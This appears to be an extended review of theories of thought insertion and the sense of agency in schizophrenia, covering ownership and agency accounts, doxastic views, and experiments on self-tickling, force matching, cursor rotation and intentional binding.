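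Martin and Pacherie's own explanation starts from the fact that thoughts have triggers. A man exercising at the gym suddenly thinks that he must not forget his laptop for the evening's meeting. The thought surprises him because it is unrelated to what he was thinking about. But his memory of the meeting triggered it, or perhaps a glimpse of the laptop through the locker-room door, and his mind connected the thought with its trigger as it occurred. Martin and Pacherie describe such a thought as coming "out of the blue" but not "out of nowhere". They call the fit between a thought and the thoughts before it *semantic coherence*, and the connection between a thought and its causes *causal coherence*. The laptop thought lacks semantic coherence but has causal coherence, which they consider both necessary and sufficient for a sense of ownership. On their account, the mind fails to connect an inserted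 thought with its trigger, so the thought seems to come from nowhere.

This lets them distinguish inserted thoughts from stray ones, which the standard view struggled to do. The man need not be able to say what made him think of his laptop. The connection may have lasted only a moment, or he may never have consciously noticed the trigger, as when a stimulus too faint to notice still affects how people respond to the next one.

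Martin and Pacherie support the idea with evidence that people with schizophrenia have trouble combining things with their context. In 1980 Place and Gilmore briefly showed patients and healthy people arrays of two to six lines and asked them to count the lines. Some arrays had lines all pointing the same way, which are easy to see as a group, and others mixed horizontal and vertical lines. The patients did worse than the healthy people on the uniform arrays but better on the mixed ones. Inattention or lack of effort could not explain the better score. For thoughts, Martin and Pacherie suspect a fault in working memory, the capacity to hold and combine information for a short time, which is impaired in many patients. Because the impairment is only partial, the connection to context would fail for some thoughts and not others.

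The woman with thoughts about death fits this account well. Martin and Pacherie treat attributing a thought to another person as a second step, in which a patient tries to explain a thought that seemed to have no source, and she has not settled on an explanation.

Counting lines is very different from disowning a thought, though. Working memory problems are widespread in schizophrenia, but most patients report no inserted thoughts. The account of stray thoughts is also hard to test, because if the connection between a thought and its trigger can be momentary and unconscious, the only sign of it may be that the person regards the thought as his own.

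One part of the account is easier to check. Martin and Pacherie expect the connection between a thought and its trigger to survive when the trigger is conspicuous, so patients should seldom disown a thought that something obvious has just set off. Mellor's patient fits this, having owned the thoughts about the garden that the view from the window prompted. One case is not much support, but researchers could ask patients to note what was happening just before each inserted thought.

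Maiese accepts that ownership depends on connecting thoughts with their causes and context, but she thinks this process involves the whole body. In her view, people's feelings normally pick out what matters to them in a situation, and when these feelings weaken, people lose their grip on both their thoughts and their bodily sensations. She therefore groups thought insertion with bodily alienation and the loss of familiarity with one's surroundings, and she suggests treatments that work through the body. Henriksen and colleagues describe patients who report early estrangement from their bodies, which supports this grouping. But such a general disturbance makes it harder to explain why a patient disowns some thoughts and not others.

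### How much of the dispute is verbal

Seeger (2013), in *Commentary on Martin & Pacherie. Out of nowhere*, argues that Martin and Pacherie are attacking a claim nobody made. Defenders of the standard view say that the patient keeps a sense of ownership, by which they mean only that he finds the thought in his own mind. Martin and Pacherie say that he loses it, by which they mean that the thought feels disconnected and abnormal, and neither side denies what the other means.

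Seeger also finds Martin and Pacherie's proposal very close to Sousa and Swiney's version of the standard view, which separates the feeling of intentionally guiding a thought from the feeling of being its causal source. Someone with a song stuck in his head lacks only the feeling of guiding it, whereas a patient with an inserted thought does not feel that he is its source. Martin and Pacherie's patient, whose thoughts come from nowhere, seems to be in the same position.

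| | What owning a thought means | Does the patient still own it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher | Being the one who experiences it | Yes |
| Billon | Its feeling like one's own from the inside | No |
| Bortolotti and Broome | Acknowledging it as one's own | No |
| Martin and Pacherie | Its feeling as if it belongs to one, because the mind has connected it with its causes | No |
| Henriksen and colleagues (perspectival ownership) | Its appearing to one as it can to nobody else | Yes, though in a disturbed form |

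The answers in the last column are to different questions, so the disagreement over whether patients lose ownership is largely verbal. These philosophers all agree that the patient has a thought and disowns it, whereas *Thought Insertion Clarified* treats the experience as something closer to perception.

In replying that the critics' more demanding kind of ownership depends on agency, Gallagher treats disowning a thought as a judgement. A patient may disown a thought on reflection because it already felt alien, and Gallagher suggests that it felt alien because the feeling of agency was missing. This is a good reply to Bortolotti and Broome, since a person can acknowledge a thought on reflection. It works less well against Billon, whom Gallagher answers at the same time, because Billon claims that the thought doesn't feel like the patient's own even before any judgement about it.

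Billon also thinks the sense of agency depends on the sense of ownership, not the other way around. He argues that feeling like the agent of an action means feeling that the intention behind it is one's own, so someone who lost the sense of ownership would also lose the sense of agency. Martin and Pacherie likewise treat lost agency as a consequence of lost ownership. They cite a 2012 experiment in which Kalckert and Ehrsson found that healthy people had a stronger sense of agency over a movement when the moving body part felt like their own, but did not have a stronger sense of owning the body part when they felt agency. This result counts against Gallagher only if thoughts resemble body parts in this respect, which nobody has shown.

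The two sides disagree about whether ownership depends on agency or the reverse, but examining patients who already have inserted thoughts won't settle this, because both sides expect them to lack agency and to disown the thoughts. Following patients like Spence's over time would test the critics' view as well as the standard one. Martin and Pacherie regard influenced thinking as a different fault, in which agency fails but ownership remains, so they have no particular reason to expect it to turn into thought insertion.

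## Inserted thoughts as perceptions or beliefs

Some philosophers think that a patient with inserted thoughts has lost agency, and others think he has lost ownership. Both assume that Frith's patient is thinking "Kill God" much as anyone might, but that his thinking lacks a feature it would normally have. His experience may instead be closer to hearing than to thinking, or the problem may mainly be what he has come to believe. One philosopher denies that he has the thought at all.

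### Between thinking and hearing

In *Thought Insertion Clarified*, Matthew Ratcliffe and Sam Wilkinson distinguish an episode of thinking from its content, and they argue that philosophers have conflated the two. When two people think that it is raining, there are two episodes of thinking with the same content. Mellor's patient says that Eamonn Andrews flashes thoughts onto her mind. She could mean that Andrews's thinking goes on inside her head, or only that its results appear there, as words typed elsewhere appear on a screen.

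Ratcliffe and Wilkinson favour the second reading. On their view, the patient experiences the kind of content people normally think, but in the way people normally perceive things, as something present that comes from elsewhere. They hold that he is not mistaken about who is doing his thinking.

That would make inserted thoughts very similar to some heard voices. In a 1997 study by Leudar and colleagues, 71% of the participants heard voices only inside their heads, and some people say that such voices have no sound. Someone could just as well describe a soundless voice as a thought that she did not think. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson conclude that the two descriptions refer to the same experience. They rely on a 2013 internet questionnaire, in which one respondent compared the voice in their head to "another person's thoughts" and another placed it on "some kind of border between thinking and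 hearing".

These reports show that some people use both descriptions for one experience. However, the two respondents had diagnoses of borderline personality disorder and major depression. The questionnaire also asked about "voices and voice-like experiences", so it probably attracted people who already thought of their experiences as voices. A patient like Frith's might not describe his thoughts this way.

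Wilkinson and Alderson-Day ask whether voices and inserted thoughts are variations on one kind of experience, some more audible than others, or separate phenomena that need separate explanations. Researchers think voices are much more common, and patients who report both may be using two terms because they notice a difference. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson can reply that many of these patients are contrasting inserted thoughts with voices outside the head, which their claim does not cover. A better test would be to ask people who report both inserted thoughts and soundless inner voices whether they can tell the two apart, which should be difficult if the claim is right.

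Ratcliffe and Wilkinson also find the distinction between agency and ownership unhelpful here. A woman looking at a chair has an experience of the chair, but the chair is not part of her mind. They think the patient is in the same position with respect to the inserted content, so saying that he still "owns" it adds nothing to saying that he did not produce it. Agency doesn't separate thinking from perceiving either, since people look and listen actively, and a song can start in someone's head without any effort. In their view, the question is why the patient's experiences of thinking and perceiving have become hard to distinguish.

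Gallagher could fairly answer that he just means a content that seems not to be self-produced when he describes a thought as lacking a sense of agency. To that extent the dispute is about terminology. But Ratcliffe and Wilkinson avoid the difficulty of explaining how a person could experience an act of thinking as somebody else's.

### Dreading a thought

Ratcliffe and Wilkinson's explanation of how this happens, which they offer for only some cases, begins with the fact that a thought can take time to form. A traveller at the airport feels that something is wrong, then that she has forgotten something, and finally that it is her passport. They suggest that a person who dreads thoughts such as "you are worthless" may feel one forming and try but fail to avoid it. Her anxiety makes the thought seem like a threat she faces, so she experiences it somewhat as she would an abusive letter that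 she could not stop reading.

On this account the patient anticipates the thought. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson think that theories based on a failure of prediction have trouble explaining voices that people expect, and they cite Nayani and David's survey, in which 38% of participants could start a voice themselves. The account also explains why so many voices are abusive, since people dread insults.

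The parent who keeps picturing the baby falling is again a problem, since she dreads the picture but still regards it as hers. Ratcliffe and Wilkinson could reply that anxiety has this effect mainly in people who are already prone to confuse thinking with perceiving, and that she is not. Their account would then explain both why only some people have the symptom and why only some of their thoughts are affected, which most rival accounts don't. It doesn't explain neutral or welcome thoughts, such as the "solemn thoughts" that one patient attributed to God. Researchers could test the account by asking patients to record their anxiety through the day and checking whether it rises before an inserted thought, as some evidence suggests it does before patients hear a voice.

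### Whether there is a thought at all

People who report thought insertion claim that there was a thought and that someone inserted it. No theorist believes the second claim, but nearly all believe the first. In *Thought Insertion without Thought*, Patel calls this assumption *realism* and asks why theorists make it.

Someone who dreams of running a mile does not actually run one. Patel holds that someone who dreams of thinking that blueberries taste good likewise does not actually think it. He proposes that a patient with an inserted thought is in a similar state while awake. On this view, which Patel calls *simulationism*, the patient simulates the whole event of another person's thought arriving in his mind, and has no real thought that matches this description.

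Patel considers three defences of realism. The first is that patients say they have the thoughts. But they also say that somebody inserted them, and believing only the ordinary parts of a report would give the wrong answer in the blueberry example. The second is that if it seems to a person that he is having a thought, then he is having it. Patel answers with a novelist who imagines plotting her husband's murder and becomes so absorbed that she worries she really was plotting it. The third is a brain-imaging study in which highly suggestible volunteers had less activity in language areas when they believed that an engineer was inserting the ends of sentences into their minds. Patel replies that the volunteers may only have been simulating the insertion.

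Patel's own argument comes from how people talk about such experiences. A woman who says "I flew through the sky" after a dream sounds as if she is reporting a fact, but everyone understands that she is describing the dream. Elyn Saks, an academic who wrote a memoir of her psychosis, recalled that ideas came into her head and belonged to the houses around her. She knows that houses don't have ideas, so she must be describing how things seemed. Patel thinks it would be strange to read the part about the houses this way but take the part about ideas coming into her head as a statement of fact.

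People often mix the two, though. A man who says that he had a terrible headache and that a drill was going through his skull is reporting a real pain and an imaginary drill. Patel's example is also badly chosen, because the sentence about the garden from Mellor's patient reports one of the patient's own thoughts, not an inserted one.

Simulating a thought is also much closer to having one than dreaming of a run is to running. Patel allows that imagining something counts as thinking it in a broad sense of "thought", and in that sense his patient may have the thought "Kill God" after all. The view matters more for its implications about causes. If Patel is right, the episode might have been set off by stress, or by a thought such as "this is stressful". Agency and ownership theorists would then have no reason to look for a process that makes the thought "Kill God" feel foreign, as they have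 been doing.

Patel accepts patients' reports of how things seemed to them but denies that they had the thoughts they describe. Stuck songs, which are real thoughts, are not a problem for his view, but it does not explain why a patient simulates one inserted thought rather than another. The view is also hard to test. Patel says that brain scans would not distinguish a thought from a simulated one, and he leaves open how a simulated thought affects what the patient does next. He also accepts that his view won't help anyone imagine the experience. He compares this with mania, where knowing that a divorce and lack of sleep caused an episode does not tell anyone how the episode felt.

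### Believing an experience or explaining it

In *Subjective Misidentification and Thought Insertion*, Matthew Parrott (2017) accepts that an inserted thought is a thought but denies that anything is missing from it. He argues that the patient is aware of the thought in the ordinary way and also has a sense that this awareness is highly unusual. This fits the remark that it was "just like my mind working, but it isn't". It also separates inserted thoughts from stuck songs, which don't seem unusual in this way. But the added sense needs a cause, as does Billon and Kriegel's feeling of alienness.

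Parrott adds a second step, in which a delusional pattern of thinking leads the patient to believe that someone is inserting thoughts. Two years earlier, in the commentary *Explaining Inserted Thoughts*, Parrott (2015) had pointed out that patients' reports often have the form of causal explanations. One patient said that a thought had been "given to me electrically". Patients explain other experiences in much the same way, as when one attributed his distress to neighbours broadcasting their voices by black magic.

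Many philosophers hold that a delusion is an abnormal belief and that a strange experience is its immediate cause. They call this the *doxastic* approach. *Making sense of the doxastic approach to thought insertion* (López-Silva, 2024) examines two versions. On an *endorsement* account, the patient believes what he experiences, as someone who sees rain believes that it is raining. On an *explanationist* account, he experiences something less definite and forms the belief to make sense of it, as someone might conclude that it is raining from a tapping on the window and a change in the light.

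| | What Frith's patient experiences | What he adds |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Chris putting a thought into his mind | Nothing |
| Explanation | A thought that seems strange or not his | That Chris put it there |
| López-Silva's hybrid | A thought that seems inserted | That Chris is the one responsible |

Endorsement accounts easily explain patients who are certain from the start, but many are not. One said it was "as if" his girlfriend could read his thoughts. Roberta Payne, who has had inserted thoughts herself, told López-Silva that in the months before her delusions she sometimes had to touch a coffee table to make sure it was real. Someone in that state seems unlikely to take a new experience at face value. Her report better fits the explanationist view that patients are confused for some time and then reach an explanation that seems to settle everything.

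Defenders of the endorsement account reply that patients with schizophrenia often keep track of two realities, the one they share with other people and a private one. A patient could be certain within the private reality and have doubts because it conflicts with the shared one. López-Silva thinks varying certainty is compatible with both accounts, so it does not favor either.

Parrott objects that if patients believe what they experience, then Frith's patient must have had an experience that was both like his own mind working and not like it. The philosopher Michael Sollberger, who defends this endorsement view, compares such an experience to the waterfall illusion. After people stare at falling water, the rocks beside it can seem to move without going anywhere. López-Silva doubts that the illusion presents motion and stillness at once, or that a thought could be experienced in a similarly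 contradictory way. Even if it could, he sees no reason why a patient would believe the experience.

The larger difficulty for endorsement is to say how an experience could include Chris. A missing sense of agency might make a thought seem not to be the patient's own, but that doesn't make it seem to be Chris's. Explanationists avoid this problem, but Chris is a very poor explanation, and relatives and doctors usually suggest better ones. López-Silva answers for them that a patient whose whole world has become strange may not notice the better explanations or be able to weigh them.

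López-Silva suggests that both processes contribute to a single belief. A person may see that something is behind the table and conclude that it is a dog. In the same way, a patient may experience a thought as inserted and then connect it with a radio in the room or a man he happens to remember. López-Silva presents this only as a possibility, but an observation by Christoph Hoerl, cited by Ratcliffe and Wilkinson, supports it. Hoerl noted that patients are much surer that the thoughts are not theirs than about how anyone else is involved. The woman with thoughts about death was one of these patients.

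Interviews soon after the symptom begins could help decide between these accounts. If patients say who or what inserted a thought as soon as they disown it, that would favour the endorsement account, while a delay would favour an explanation or hybrid account. None of them explains by itself why only some thoughts are affected, because each relies on an earlier experience to distinguish those thoughts.

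### A belief without a special experience

Peter Langland-Hassan used to defend a two-factor theory of this kind, in which the strange experience comes from inner speech that the brain fails to recognise as its own. He now doubts that there is any experience common to inserted thoughts. In *Thought Insertion as a Persecutory Delusion*, he argues that the symptom is a belief, usually one form of the belief that other people mean the patient harm. Nobody looks for a special kind of experience that produces the specific delusion of being pursued by a spy agency, and he thinks it is equally pointless to look for one behind delusions about inserted thoughts.

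One of his reasons is that two-factor theories work best for people with a single delusion, such as the belief that an impostor has replaced a relative. Patients with schizophrenia usually have several delusions on different subjects, and it would be an odd coincidence if a separate fault produced each one. Persecutory delusions also occur in more than 70% of people with first psychotic symptoms.

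He also points out that clinicians have not settled what they are diagnosing. Mullins and Spence offered two definitions as evidence that the term was reliable. In the first, the patient *believes* that thoughts which are not his have been inserted into his mind, and in the second, he *experiences* such thoughts intruding. Someone could meet either definition without meeting the other, so two clinics using different definitions could count different patients. Langland-Hassan adopts the first.

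His view avoids the problem of why only some thoughts are affected, since the affected thoughts need not have anything in common. It is harder to reconcile with the patient who told foreign thoughts from her own by how they felt. Langland-Hassan could reply that the belief produces the feeling, much as a second-hand coat may feel different to someone who learns that it belonged to a murderer. The man who attributed solemn thoughts to God does not seem persecuted, but the claim is only about most cases.

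Statistical studies that group symptoms by how often they occur together do not put thought insertion with persecutory delusions. Langland-Hassan replies, in part, that patients' delusions change considerably over time. Treatment would be a more direct test, and he says the value of his proposal depends on whether treatments for persecutory delusions also work for thought insertion. Even if they did, his opponents could say that the treatment had changed only the belief. They would have a good case if patients stopped believing that anyone was inserting thoughts but still found some of their thoughts foreign.

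Some people may already be in that position. Patel quotes a contributor to an online schizophrenia forum who put "inserted" in quotation marks but still wrote that the thoughts seemed foreign. If he no longer believed that anyone was sending them, he had the experience without the delusion, and he did not have thought insertion under the definition Langland-Hassan prefers.

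## How people recognise their own movements

Most theories of thought insertion require something that singles out certain thoughts before the patient disowns them. Researchers cannot look for it directly, because a thought has no position or speed to compare with what the thinker intended. A movement has both, so an experimenter can delay a touch by a fifth of a second, or turn a cursor away from the path of the hand, and find out when people stop regarding the result as their own doing. Much of the research on passivity experiences has therefore concerned the hands, starting from a theory of how the brain controls them.

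### From goal to sensation

Suppose a woman reaches for a cup of coffee. Her brain starts with a goal, which is to have her fingers around the handle, and computes a motor command for the muscles of her arm. It also sends a copy of the command, the *efference copy*, to a mechanism called the *forward model*. The forward model predicts what she will feel and see if the muscles obey, such as the stretch in her elbow and the sight of her hand nearing the cup. A moment later the actual sensations arrive, and a *comparator* works out how far they differ from the prediction:

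difference = actual result − predicted result.

The brain uses the prediction mainly to control the arm. Signals from the hand take time to reach the brain, so if it waited for them it would correct every mistake late. With a forward model, it can compare the predicted result with the goal and change the command before the hand goes wrong. Lukitsch (2025), in *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, warns against confusing this comparison with the one between predicted and actual results after the movement. By Lukitsch's account, Frith's original theory of passivity experiences relied on the earlier comparison, between what a person intends and what the forward model predicts. Later versions rely on the comparison with the actual result, and most experiments test those versions.

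In the later versions, a movement seems to be the woman's own when her sensations match the prediction. If a friend lifts her arm, her brain has issued no command and predicted nothing, so the movement seems to come from outside. A comparison with the goal couldn't explain how people recognise their own movements, because they also recognise the ones that fail. A darts player often knows as the dart leaves her hand that it will miss. The result differs from her goal but matches her prediction, and she has no doubt that the bad throw was hers.

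People don't always take a mismatch between prediction and sensation as a sign of another agent. When someone picks up an empty milk carton, thinking it is full, her arm shoots upwards, but she concludes that the carton was empty, not that somebody else lifted it. A comparator theory of passivity therefore has to explain why people attribute some mismatches to another agent and others to their own misjudgement.

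### Touching oneself

A prediction of this kind would explain why people cannot tickle themselves. In 1998 researchers in London scanned the brains of six healthy volunteers, each with a piece of soft foam against the left palm. Either the volunteer, using the right hand, or an experimenter outside the scanner moved the foam up and down with a rod. In other trials the volunteers moved the rod without the foam touching the palm, or lay still, so that the researchers could allow for brain activity caused by movement or touch alone.

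Areas of the cortex that process touch responded less when the volunteers stroked their own palms than when the experimenter did it. Part of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement, was less active during movements that caused a touch than during movements that did not. The researchers proposed that the cerebellum predicts the touch and that the cortex responds weakly because the touch matches the prediction.

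Six people is a small sample, and the scans don't directly show a prediction passing from the cerebellum to the cortex. The same researchers had better evidence that the prediction is specific. They used two robots to turn the movement of a volunteer's left hand into a touch on the right palm, which they could delay by up to 200 milliseconds. The longer the delay, the more ticklish the volunteers found the touch, although the hand made the same movement and the palm received the same stimulus. If moving simply dulled the sense of touch, the delay should have made no difference.

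These volunteers rated how ticklish the touch was but not whose it seemed to be, and a touch can feel more ticklish without seeming to be someone else's. Tickling is still only partly understood. Kilteni, who researches it, described it to The Scientist as "a big enigma for neuroscience".

Blakemore, Smith and colleagues (2000), in *The perception of self-produced sensory stimuli in patients with auditory hallucinations*, tested people with schizophrenia, people with bipolar disorder or depression, and healthy people. Participants rated touches on their left palm, made either by their own right hand or by the experimenter. The healthy people, and the patients who had neither heard voices nor had passivity experiences, found their own touch less intense, less tickly and less pleasant than the experimenter's. Patients with those symptoms rated the two touches much the same. The difference depended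 on symptoms rather than diagnosis, as the theory implies if the fault causes the symptoms. But the researchers grouped patients who heard voices with patients who had passivity experiences, so the result doesn't tie the fault to passivity in particular.

Ratings also depend on how people use a scale. Shergill and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence for Sensory Prediction Deficits in Schizophrenia*, avoided this by asking people to match a force. A motor pressed on each participant's left index finger, and the participant then tried to reproduce the pressure, either by pressing on the finger directly with the other hand or by using a joystick that controlled the motor. Healthy people press too hard when they use their own hand directly, because pressure they produce this way feels weaker than the same pressure from outside.

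The 20 patients with schizophrenia made this mistake to a lesser extent than the 20 healthy people. The excess over the target made up 27.5% of the force that the patients applied, compared with 43.5% for the healthy group. For a target of 1 newton, patients would press with about 1.4 newtons and healthy people with about 1.8. With the joystick, where earlier work suggested that people make no such prediction, the two groups did equally well. The patients were therefore more accurate only in the condition where a good prediction causes errors. Poor attention or a wish to please the experimenter are unlikely to explain that pattern. Nineteen of the 20 patients were taking antipsychotic drugs, but performance did not vary systematically with dose.

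The patients still felt their own pressure as much weaker than it was, so their predictions were impaired but far from absent. Shergill and colleagues did not examine patients with delusions of control separately. They proposed following patients over time and comparing them with people who have bipolar disorder to find out how specific the impairment is.

### A cursor turned by ten degrees

A weak prediction could be wrong in the same way every time, or right on average but unreliable. The difference matters because an unreliable prediction can lead people both to accept movements that aren't theirs and to reject movements that are.

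Suppose a man pushes his hand straight ahead while watching a cursor on a screen that hides the hand. The experimenter has turned the cursor's path 10 degrees to the right. The man's forward model predicts that the cursor will go straight ahead, but its predictions vary a little from one movement to the next. If their standard deviation is 5 degrees, the rotation is two standard deviations, and only about one in 20 of his ordinary movements would produce a mismatch that large. If it is 15 degrees, the rotation is two thirds of a standard deviation, and about half of his ordinary movements would produce a larger mismatch, so he would have almost no evidence that the cursor's path had been altered.

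What he concludes also depends on how large a mismatch he tolerates. Let him disown the cursor whenever the mismatch exceeds 8 degrees, which is 1.6 standard deviations for the reliable predictor. Someone with unreliable predictions could keep the same limit, or he could widen it in proportion to his noise, to 24 degrees. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the man sees the cursor perfectly, he will disown it this often:

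| | Noise 5°, limit 8° | Noise 15°, limit 8° | Noise 15°, limit 24° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor follows the hand | 11% | 59% | 11% |
| Cursor turned by 10° | 66% | 67% | 19% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. If the man's predictions are unreliable and his limit stays the same, he disowns most of his own movements, as someone with a delusion of control might. If he adjusts the limit to allow for the noise, he disowns his own movements no more often than anyone else, but he accepts four out of five rotated movements as his.

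In a 2010 experiment by Matthis Synofzik and colleagues, patients with schizophrenia and healthy people made pointing movements in a virtual-reality set-up that rotated what they saw of the movement. The patients needed a larger rotation before they noticed it, and those who needed the largest tended to have the strongest delusions of control. When the researchers removed the visual feedback and asked participants where they had pointed, the patients' answers varied more than those of healthy people. According to Roth, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Impaired perception of temporal contiguity between action and effect*, the forward models of patients with schizophrenia are imprecise but, on average, as accurate as those of healthy people.

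Like the man in the last column, the patients in this experiment accepted too many movements as their own. Louzolo, Kalckert and Petrovic (2015), in *When Passive Feels Active*, call this "over-inclusive agency" and point out that it is a puzzle for the comparator model. If a failed prediction makes people feel that their movements come from outside, the patients should have claimed fewer movements. Other studies have also found that patients are more likely than healthy people to claim a movement they see on a screen, even when it differs greatly from the one they made.

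Louzolo and colleagues suggest that people prone to delusions also give unusual weight to sensations from outside. They tested 71 healthy volunteers, each with one hand hidden in a box under a model hand. A lightweight stick joined the volunteer's index finger to the model's, so the two moved together. In the active conditions, the volunteer moved the finger. In the passive conditions, the experimenter moved it, so there was no motor command and nothing for a forward model to predict.

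In the passive conditions, volunteers who scored higher on a questionnaire about delusion-like experiences reported more agency over the model's finger. In the active conditions, scores made no difference. Louzolo and colleagues think that delusion-prone people rely more on what they see, and that weak predictions cancel out this effect when they move for themselves. The correlation in the passive conditions was weak (0.23), and the volunteers were healthy. In *Bodily Experience in Schizophrenia*, Klaver and Dijkerman (2016) describe a study in which patients with current passivity symptoms, unlike other patients, still felt that a video image of their hand was theirs when it lagged half a second behind. They note that nobody had replicated this finding.

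### The time between an action and its effect

Many researchers prefer an indirect measure of whether people feel they caused something, because asking them may reveal only what they think the right answer is. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they judge the press and the tone to be closer together in time than they were. Haggard called this shortening *intentional binding*. When the movement is involuntary, people judge the interval to be longer than it was. Researchers measure binding by having people report the position of a fast clock hand when they pressed the key or heard the tone, or by having them estimate the interval. The clock method shows whether the press or the tone seemed to shift, but estimating the interval is quicker and works better alongside complicated tasks.

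Voss, Moore and colleagues (2010), in *Altered awareness of action in schizophrenia*, used binding to test whether people connect an action with its effect by predicting the effect or by working out the connection afterwards. They varied how likely a key press was to produce a tone. If people predict the tone, then whenever a tone is likely the press should seem to happen later, closer to the time of the tone, even on trials when no tone comes. If people work out afterwards that the press caused the tone, this shift should appear only when there is a tone. Healthy people's binding depended on how predictable the tone was. In the patients with schizophrenia it depended mostly on whether the tone had occurred, so they seemed to connect the action with its effect only afterwards.

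Other binding studies have produced conflicting results about the direction of change. Several found stronger binding in patients with schizophrenia than in healthy people. Klaver and Dijkerman cite evidence that patients with passivity symptoms in particular perceive events as closer together in time than they are. Roth and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had mixed patients who felt too little agency with patients who felt too much, such as those with grandiose delusions, and had not asked patients how much control they felt.

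Researchers tested 10 patients with delusions of control, 10 patients without them and 20 healthy people. Each participant pressed a start button, and a light flashed half a second later. They had to press a second button when the flash was due, so an early press meant that the flash seemed to come early. In other blocks, a machine pressed the start button, or a signal light merely came on before the flash.

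When they could see the flash, healthy people pressed 52 milliseconds earlier after their own start than after the signal light. Patients without delusions of control pressed 80 milliseconds earlier, which was not reliably different from the healthy group. Patients with the delusions pressed about 25 milliseconds later, which was not statistically distinguishable from no binding. Across all 20 patients, more severe delusions of control went with weaker binding. The experimenter did not know which patients had the delusions. The groups were equally good at timing the flash after a signal light, so a general difficulty with the task doesn't explain the result.

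Roth and colleagues also asked who or what had determined the time of the flash. None of the patients with delusions of control answered "I", and their answers mostly favoured the computer. This question was less well chosen than the task, because a computer had fixed the interval and even the healthy people scored only 1.8 out of 5 on an index combining how many chose "I" with how sure they were.

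Healthy people also pressed 20 milliseconds early when the machine had pressed the start button for them. Some binding therefore comes from seeing one event cause another. Roth and colleagues conclude that only the extra binding after a person's own action, about 32 milliseconds in this case, should count as a measure of the sense of agency. By that standard, researchers can't tell how much of a binding effect comes from agency unless the experiment includes a condition with an external cause.

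Even the extra part may reflect other influences. *Errors or Adaptations?*, a 2026 review of theories that explain psychiatric symptoms through prediction, mentions findings that depressive traits and sexual arousal both weaken binding. Depression is common in people with schizophrenia, so patients could show less binding because some are depressed or exhausted. This is a fair objection to comparisons between patients and healthy people, but it is weaker against Roth and colleagues' comparison of two patient groups with similar levels of general symptoms, though both groups were small.

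This question matters for the whole literature because researchers use the measure widely. *Agency in schizophrenia and autism*, a systematic review of the literature up to May 2023, found 24 studies of agency in schizophrenia, which used tasks of this sort more than any other.

### Combining several cues

In one experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues, a participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides while someone behind her reached through the sleeves. She reported some control over the other person's arms, especially if she heard instructions announcing each movement beforehand. She had sent no motor command to those arms, so no forward model could have predicted their movements. People must be able to get some sense of agency from other evidence, such as hearing about a movement before seeing it.

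In 2008, Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen used findings like this to argue that the comparator supplies only one cue among several. They also distinguished two levels, a *feeling of agency* and a *judgement of agency*, much as Gallagher separates the sense of agency from its attribution, but they added an account of what goes into each. The judgement, for instance, can depend on beliefs, circumstances and what other people say.

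Later work expressed the combination of cues as a formula. If a man's forward model puts the direction of his hand at *P* and his eyes put it at *V*, his best estimate is

estimate = *w* × *P* + (1 − *w*) × *V*, where *w* = (1/σ*ₚ*²) / (1/σ*ₚ*² + 1/σ*ᵥ*²).

Here σ*ₚ* and σ*ᵥ* are the standard deviations of the prediction and of vision, so a less reliable cue gets less weight. In the cursor example, *P* is 0 degrees and *V* is 10. Suppose vision is no longer perfect but has a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If the prediction is equally reliable, both cues get a weight of one half, and the man thinks his hand went 5 degrees to the right. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 15 degrees, its weight falls to 0.1, and he thinks his hand went 9 degrees to the right. That is close to where he saw the cursor go, so he has little reason to disown its movement.

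Synofzik and colleagues found much the same thing in 2010. They rotated the display while people pointed and asked them to judge where they had pointed. Patients' answers followed the rotated image more closely than healthy people's did. Weighting therefore explains over-inclusive agency without assuming a separate fault. A patient whose predictions are unreliable depends on what he sees, so he claims a movement as his own if it looks like his.

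The formula assumes that both cues concern the same event, so it would not apply to a key press and an unrelated flash of lightning. Roth and colleagues point out that the brain must first estimate how likely it is that the action caused the event, and they suggest that this estimate is too low in patients with delusions of control. These patients would then treat an action and its effect as separate events, which would explain why the two did not seem closer in time. But Roth and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable predictions could equally be the cause, because their experiment did not measure the patients' forward models.

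People's sense of control also draws on cues that come before they act. Voss, Chambon and colleagues, in *In and out of control brain mechanisms linking fluency of action selection*, showed participants a prompt too brief to notice. It affected both how quickly they chose an action and how much control they reported over what followed. Lukitsch describes the sense of effort as another contributor. Someone crossing rocky ground must keep correcting small prediction errors, and on some recent theories she feels in control because she keeps overcoming them. A comparator that treated every error as a sign of outside influence would misclassify her movements as externally caused.

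The feeling and the judgement of agency can also differ. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people give a command to a computer, whose response led to a further outcome. By the binding measure, the participants felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final outcome. But when asked, they judged that they had caused the outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their command had been specific. If binding partly measures perceived cause, the evidence about their feeling is less certain than the evidence about their judgement, but their answers clearly did not depend on the feeling alone.

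With so many cues and two levels, the multifactorial account can accommodate nearly any result. On this account, people whose predictions are unreliable will claim too many movements as their own when the other cues suggest "me" and too few when they suggest someone else. *The active self in autism*, another recent review, uses the same two levels to reconcile one study that found normal agency judgements in autistic people with another that found a possible deficit. Researchers can test the account only if they measure the reliability of each cue beforehand and then calculate what a person should conclude. The cursor experiments come closest to this, because researchers can measure a patient's noise on trials without feedback and compare it with his judgements on trials with feedback.

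Neither account yet explains why a patient attributes an action to somebody else. Frith (2005) suggested that patients with delusions of control have an exaggerated sense of agency, so when they feel that they are not in control of their actions, they see another agent behind them. That would fit the finding that patients claim too much agency in experiments. But some patients do not name another agent. Mellor's patient said that he did not control the fingers that picked up his pen, and added, "What they do is nothing to do with me" (quoted by Blakemore). An unreliable prediction might explain his experience, but it would not be enough to explain why a patient blamed a computer in his brain for turning him left and right.

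## Can the model of movement explain thinking?

The psychiatrist Irwin Feinberg was trying to answer a question about thoughts when he applied a model of how the brain controls movement to schizophrenia in 1978. Most thoughts arise without anyone willing them, and many are bizarre or hateful, yet people rarely doubt that they are their own. In his published letter *Hallucinations, Self-Monitoring and Historical Injustice*, Feinberg recalls concluding from this that the brain must have some system that marks the activity it generates itself, and that this system must work even for thoughts nobody intended.

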